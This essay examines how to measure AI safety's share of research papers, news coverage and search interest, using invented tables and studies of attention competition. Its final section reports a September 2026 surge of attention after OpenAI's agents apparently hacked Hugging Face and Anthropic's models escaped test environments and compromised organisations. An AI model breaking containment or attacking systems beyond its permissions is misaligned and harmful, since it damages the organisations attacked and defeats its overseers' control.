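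Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because it publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini language models, and every such paper lowers safety's share. A paper on protein structure doesn't mean the company neglects the dangers of Gemini. The author also warned against comparing the companies directly, because a post on a company's front page has to meet a different standard from an entry in an index of papers.

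The most serious objection is that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, so counting papers understates capabilities research and inflates safety's share. Suppose a company completes 100 studies a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes all the safety studies and 40 of the capabilities studies, safety makes up 20% of its papers. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only 10 of the capabilities studies, safety's share of its papers rises to 50%, while safety's share of its research stays at 10%.

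Google DeepMind has become more secretive in this way. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which the Financial Times first reported in April 2025. The embargo should affect the share most in its first six months, before the delayed papers begin to appear, while the tougher review could keep papers out of the denominator permanently. The rules can also hold back safety papers. Safety researchers at the company told the study's author that they had more trouble than others getting permission to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether the effect on safety papers or on other papers is larger.

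The author asked whether successful capability research would still come out after about six months. The reader who had raised the objection replied that it usually would not, and that only private data could show what fraction of work on the most advanced language models concerns safety. Worldwide counts also miss unpublished research. ETO's *Documentation* acknowledges that companies and armies may never write up their research, and that ETO cannot know how much of it exists.

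In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, safety articles make up between 7% and 9% of the AI articles from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Meta, compared with about 3% worldwide. The companies may devote more of their research to safety than universities do, or they may keep more of their other research secret, which would raise safety's share of what they publish.

A narrower denominator also raises the share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five leading companies and a group of top American universities. It identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 published from January 2020 to March 2025. The pooled share of 12.5% is about four times the worldwide figure.

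### Papers and effort

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. By Stephen McAleese's counts, the number of technical safety staff at most doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than fifteenfold. The staff count mostly excludes university researchers, who probably wrote many of the new papers. A student's three-month project and a team's two-year study each count as one paper, so the total could also rise because researchers split their work into smaller papers.

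Citations partly indicate a paper's influence. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Weighting each article by its citations would raise safety's share from 2% to 3.5%. This weighting is also biased, because a fast-growing field produces many new papers that cite the older ones.

Some kinds of safety work barely appear in paper counts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* warns that counting papers ignores their quality and can miss valuable research that isn't in a paper. One reader noticed that its collection contained no papers on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. The three conferences accepted only nine papers on control in eight years. Yet Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which specialises in the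 subject. That money may lead to papers later, but it will also pay for software, tests and advice to AI companies, which a count of papers would miss even if they did more to prevent harm.

Published papers are better evidence of how many researchers choose safety as a topic than of how much work they put into it. At the major conferences, the number of researchers choosing safety has grown much faster than AI research as a whole since 2022. AI companies keep much of their most advanced capability research secret, so a rising share of safety papers could mean that they are doing more safety research or just publishing less of their other work.

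## Safety's share of AI news and public attention

Public attention is harder to expand than conference programs or funding. A day has 24 hours, a front page holds only a few stories, and people who start to worry about one problem often worry less about another. Conferences, by contrast, can accept more safety papers without accepting fewer on other subjects, and safety grants and AI investment have both grown for years. Because topics compete for attention, the natural measure is often safety's share, either of all public attention or of the attention that goes to AI.

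### Competition for the front page

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) describes public attention as a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. At the time, the evening news on an American television network had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and The New York Times usually ran seven or eight stories on its front page. Even in surveys that let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

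With a single rival issue, Zhu's model of the competition is:

change in concern about A = b × (news about A × concern about B) − c × (news about B × concern about A)

News about one issue shifts people's concern to it from other issues, so the effect of coverage depends on how many people are not yet concerned about that issue. If the share of the public concerned about AI rises from 20% to 60%, the share not yet concerned falls from 80% to 40%, and the same amount of AI news shifts half as many people. This decline is due to saturation, not to people getting used to the news.

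Zhu tested the model on three issues that worried Americans in 1990 and 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. The test compared 48 weeks of opinion polls with news from The New York Times' front page and three television networks. News about the deficit reduced concern about the war, and vice versa, as the theory predicts. But news about either one made more people worry about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about damage to the economy. The three issues made up only 40% of the answers in the polls, so the test left out competition with other issues. A preliminary version suggested that studies of a single issue overestimate the effect of its news coverage by 30 to 78%, which is a reason not to study AI coverage in isolation.

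The total amount of news can also grow. Zhu considered this in 1992, when CNN was already broadcasting around the clock, and argued that more airtime doesn't give the audience more time or capacity to take in news. This argument is convincing when AI competes with inflation or war for a place among the public's main concerns, but less convincing when topics compete within AI news. A newspaper that hires three AI reporters can publish more about both safety and new products, at the expense of sport or climate change. Safety's share of AI news could fall even as more readers see stories about it.

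### The issue-attention cycle

Twenty years before Zhu, the political scientist Anthony Downs described how attention to a single problem rises and falls. "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) divides this issue-attention cycle into five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem but the public hardly notices it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, they realise what a solution would cost. In the fourth, they become discouraged or bored, often as another issue enters its own second stage. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the organisations and programmes created during the alarm may continue.

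Downs's critics object that attention sometimes lasts, and that links between issues can strengthen or suppress it. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, consider cycles and competition compatible, since an issue moves from one stage to the next by gaining attention from other issues or losing it to them.

Downs's cycle can happen after a single alarm, unlike habituation, which requires repeated ones. If AI safety news fell for six months after an accident, the decline would fit Downs's account, but showing habituation would require a second, comparable accident.

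### What a falling Google Trends line means

Google Trends, a free tool that charts interest in search terms, is a popular measure of public attention. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is always 100, according to the Google News Initiative. The chart therefore shows neither the number of searches nor the term's share of all searches.

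In this invented example, searches for "AI safety" rise for a year and then surge.

| | Start | One year later | During a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "AI safety" | 50,000 | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| All searches | 5 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| "AI safety" per million searches | 10 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Line on a chart that ends before the surge | 100 | 75 | – |
| Line on a chart that includes the surge | 20 | 15 | 100 |

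In the first year, searches for "AI safety" rose by 20%, but their share of all searches, which the chart plots, fell by 25% because total searches grew faster. The later surge then set a new peak of 100, which rescaled the two earlier points to 20 and 15, although the earlier searches hadn't changed. Someone who compared the 100 from the older chart with the 15 from the newer one would wrongly conclude that the share had fallen by 85% in the first year.

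A researcher can estimate safety's share of searches about AI by putting "AI safety" and "artificial intelligence" on the same Google Trends chart and dividing the first line by the second. This works because both lines are measured relative to the same total number of searches. The method fails for rare terms, because Google shows low volumes as zero and adds random noise to protect people's privacy. Google also warns that Trends is not an opinion poll. People may search for "AI extinction" because they are frightened or because they have seen a joke about it, and those who ask a chatbot instead may not appear in the data.

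### Three ways to count the same stories

News databases offer a wider choice of measures: the number of safety stories, their share of all news and their share of AI news. The next table, whose figures are also invented, shows all three for the same month in three successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news stories | 100,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| AI stories | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
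| AI safety stories | 100 | 240 | 400 |
| Safety's share of all news | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Safety's share of AI news | 10% | 6% | 4% |

The number of safety stories quadrupled, and their share of all news more than tripled. Their share of AI news fell by 60%. The two shares are linked:

safety's share of all news = AI's share of all news × safety's share of AI news

In year 3, AI made up 8.3% of all news and safety made up 4% of AI news, so safety's share of all news was 0.33%. That share had risen even though safety's share of AI news had fallen, because AI coverage had grown so much.

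Of the three measures, safety's share of all news best shows whether the public is likely to come across the subject. Its share of AI news better shows whether journalists who write about AI are paying more attention to danger or to products and profits. The number of safety stories is the least reliable measure over time, because it rises whenever the database adds newspapers. On a printed front page with a fixed number of stories, however, the count and the share of all news show the same trend.

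### How much AI news is about danger

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and categorize those effects. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24% of those that reported negative effects and about 2.8% of all the articles collected.

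| About 1,180 articles on existential risk, compared with | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that report negative effects of AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Articles that report any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All AI articles in the sample | 42,853 | 2.8% |

Societal risks, including job losses and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that mentioned negative effects, and legal risks, such as privacy violations, appeared in 32.9%. The shares of the six categories add up to about 115% because one article can mention several risks. Existential risk's share could therefore rise in this kind of count without any other risk's share falling.

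The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 1,060 effects and judged about 15% of GPT-4o's to be plainly wrong. The sample also leans towards free websites, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from downloading about three quarters of the articles they had selected.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, used a broader category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". It appeared in 20.0% of American articles that reported negative effects, and in 21.4% of Israeli ones. GPT-4o agreed closely with the researchers' own labels this time. But the category combines very different stories. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about chatbots with crude safeguards, and right-leaning ones about AI that could wipe out humanity. Both studies' samples cover the same 34 months, so the difference between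 7.24% in the first and 20.0% in the second is not evidence that interest in safety grew. Each study also pools those months into one figure, so neither can show whether attention rose or fell after ChatGPT came out.

Evidence on trends comes mostly from databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) reported in TIME. In 2025, incidents passed the 2024 total within ten months, which implies full-year growth of at least 20% if the pace held.

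AI incidents have not grown as a share of AI news, even though their count has risen. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* tracks news of harm from AI and of events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its website says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". That wording was on the site by May 2026, so it doesn't cover the surge that September. In January 2026, OECD researchers described the share as stable. In either case, if incidents in the monitor also grew by 50% a year, AI news must have grown at least as fast.

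The size of the share is uncertain too. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models check about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. The page lists about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or 1% and 3% of the events. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events, so any trend across that date depends on how well the relabelling worked.

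These counts don't measure attention alone, because the number of reported incidents can rise when journalists become more interested (in habituation terms, a stronger response) or when AI systems cause more harm (a more frequent stimulus). The number of articles per incident, for incidents of similar severity, would be a better test of habituation. A percentage of events can't provide this, because a hack that leads every newspaper and a South Korean student's use of AI to cheat in school exams each count as one event.

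OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses another denominator, the monitor's own reports. It sorts them into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that each theme's share follows a rising, intermittent or declining pattern. A theme's share and its total number of reports can follow different trends.

### The surge of September 2026

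*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that years of news coverage of prominent warnings about AI had increased public interest in regulating it. The paper argued that talking to people directly about existential risk might not be a workable strategy.

Ten months later, existential risk was a mainstream subject. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026 in a widely viewed post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His reply had 41 million views within days. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) linked the public's attention to both the resignation and the hack by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a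 company that hosts AI models. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) followed the same day. By 15 September, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) was describing a week of surging fears that AI would wipe out humanity.

Attention rose sharply again after a hack and a resignation, not simply because a company had released a more capable model. This is compatible with people having got used to product launches, since they could still respond strongly to a different kind of event. The surge would also be expected if the public had never paid much attention to existential risk. Newton writes that the mainstream had largely dismissed the idea as fantasy, in which case there was no strong early response to fade.

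Coxon's message was not new. Hubinger had published similar warnings for years, and another safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic in February had caused only what Newton calls a "minor stir". Newton thinks Coxon's post drew more attention because AI now seems more serious. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had escaped from their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. These incidents were also news about capabilities, since an AI has to be quite capable to break into a company. The weekend before the resignation, OpenAI had also published its own warnings, including one from its chief scientist about AI systems that improve themselves. Because these events were so close together, nobody can tell how much attention Coxon's post would have received alone.

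Newton, who writes about AI for a living, admits that the post made little impression at first because earlier resignations had been similar. This is a small piece of evidence that specialists, who have seen far more warnings than the general public, have grown used to them.

The view counts don't measure safety's share of public attention to AI, because they are totals and can include several views by the same person. A surge in safety news also increases the total amount of AI news, so safety's share rises less than the number of safety stories. If 50 of 1,000 weekly AI stories are about existential risk and a surge adds 450 more, the number of such stories rises tenfold, but their share rises about sevenfold, from 5% to 34%.

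Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. This is the competition Zhu describes, but within a single subject. It happened after the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, when attention to the government and to the ferry's owner displaced each other in the news and on Twitter. But fear of extinction could also increase concern about the other problems, as news about the deficit and the Gulf conflict increased concern about the recession. A reader who starts with Hubinger's warning may go on to ask who is building the data centres. Separate counts of stories about existential risk, weapons and data centres, before and during the surge, would show which effect was stronger.

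The surge reached politicians. On 10 September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The subject was still in the news three months later. On 5 December the OECD's monitor listed a warning of human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and another about catastrophic AI risks from the head of the British intelligence service MI6. Two warnings on one day don't show how far attention has fallen from its September peak, and some decline would be normal after any alarm. If the next hack of similar severity draws a smaller share of the news than the attack on Hugging Face did, that will be better evidence of habituation.
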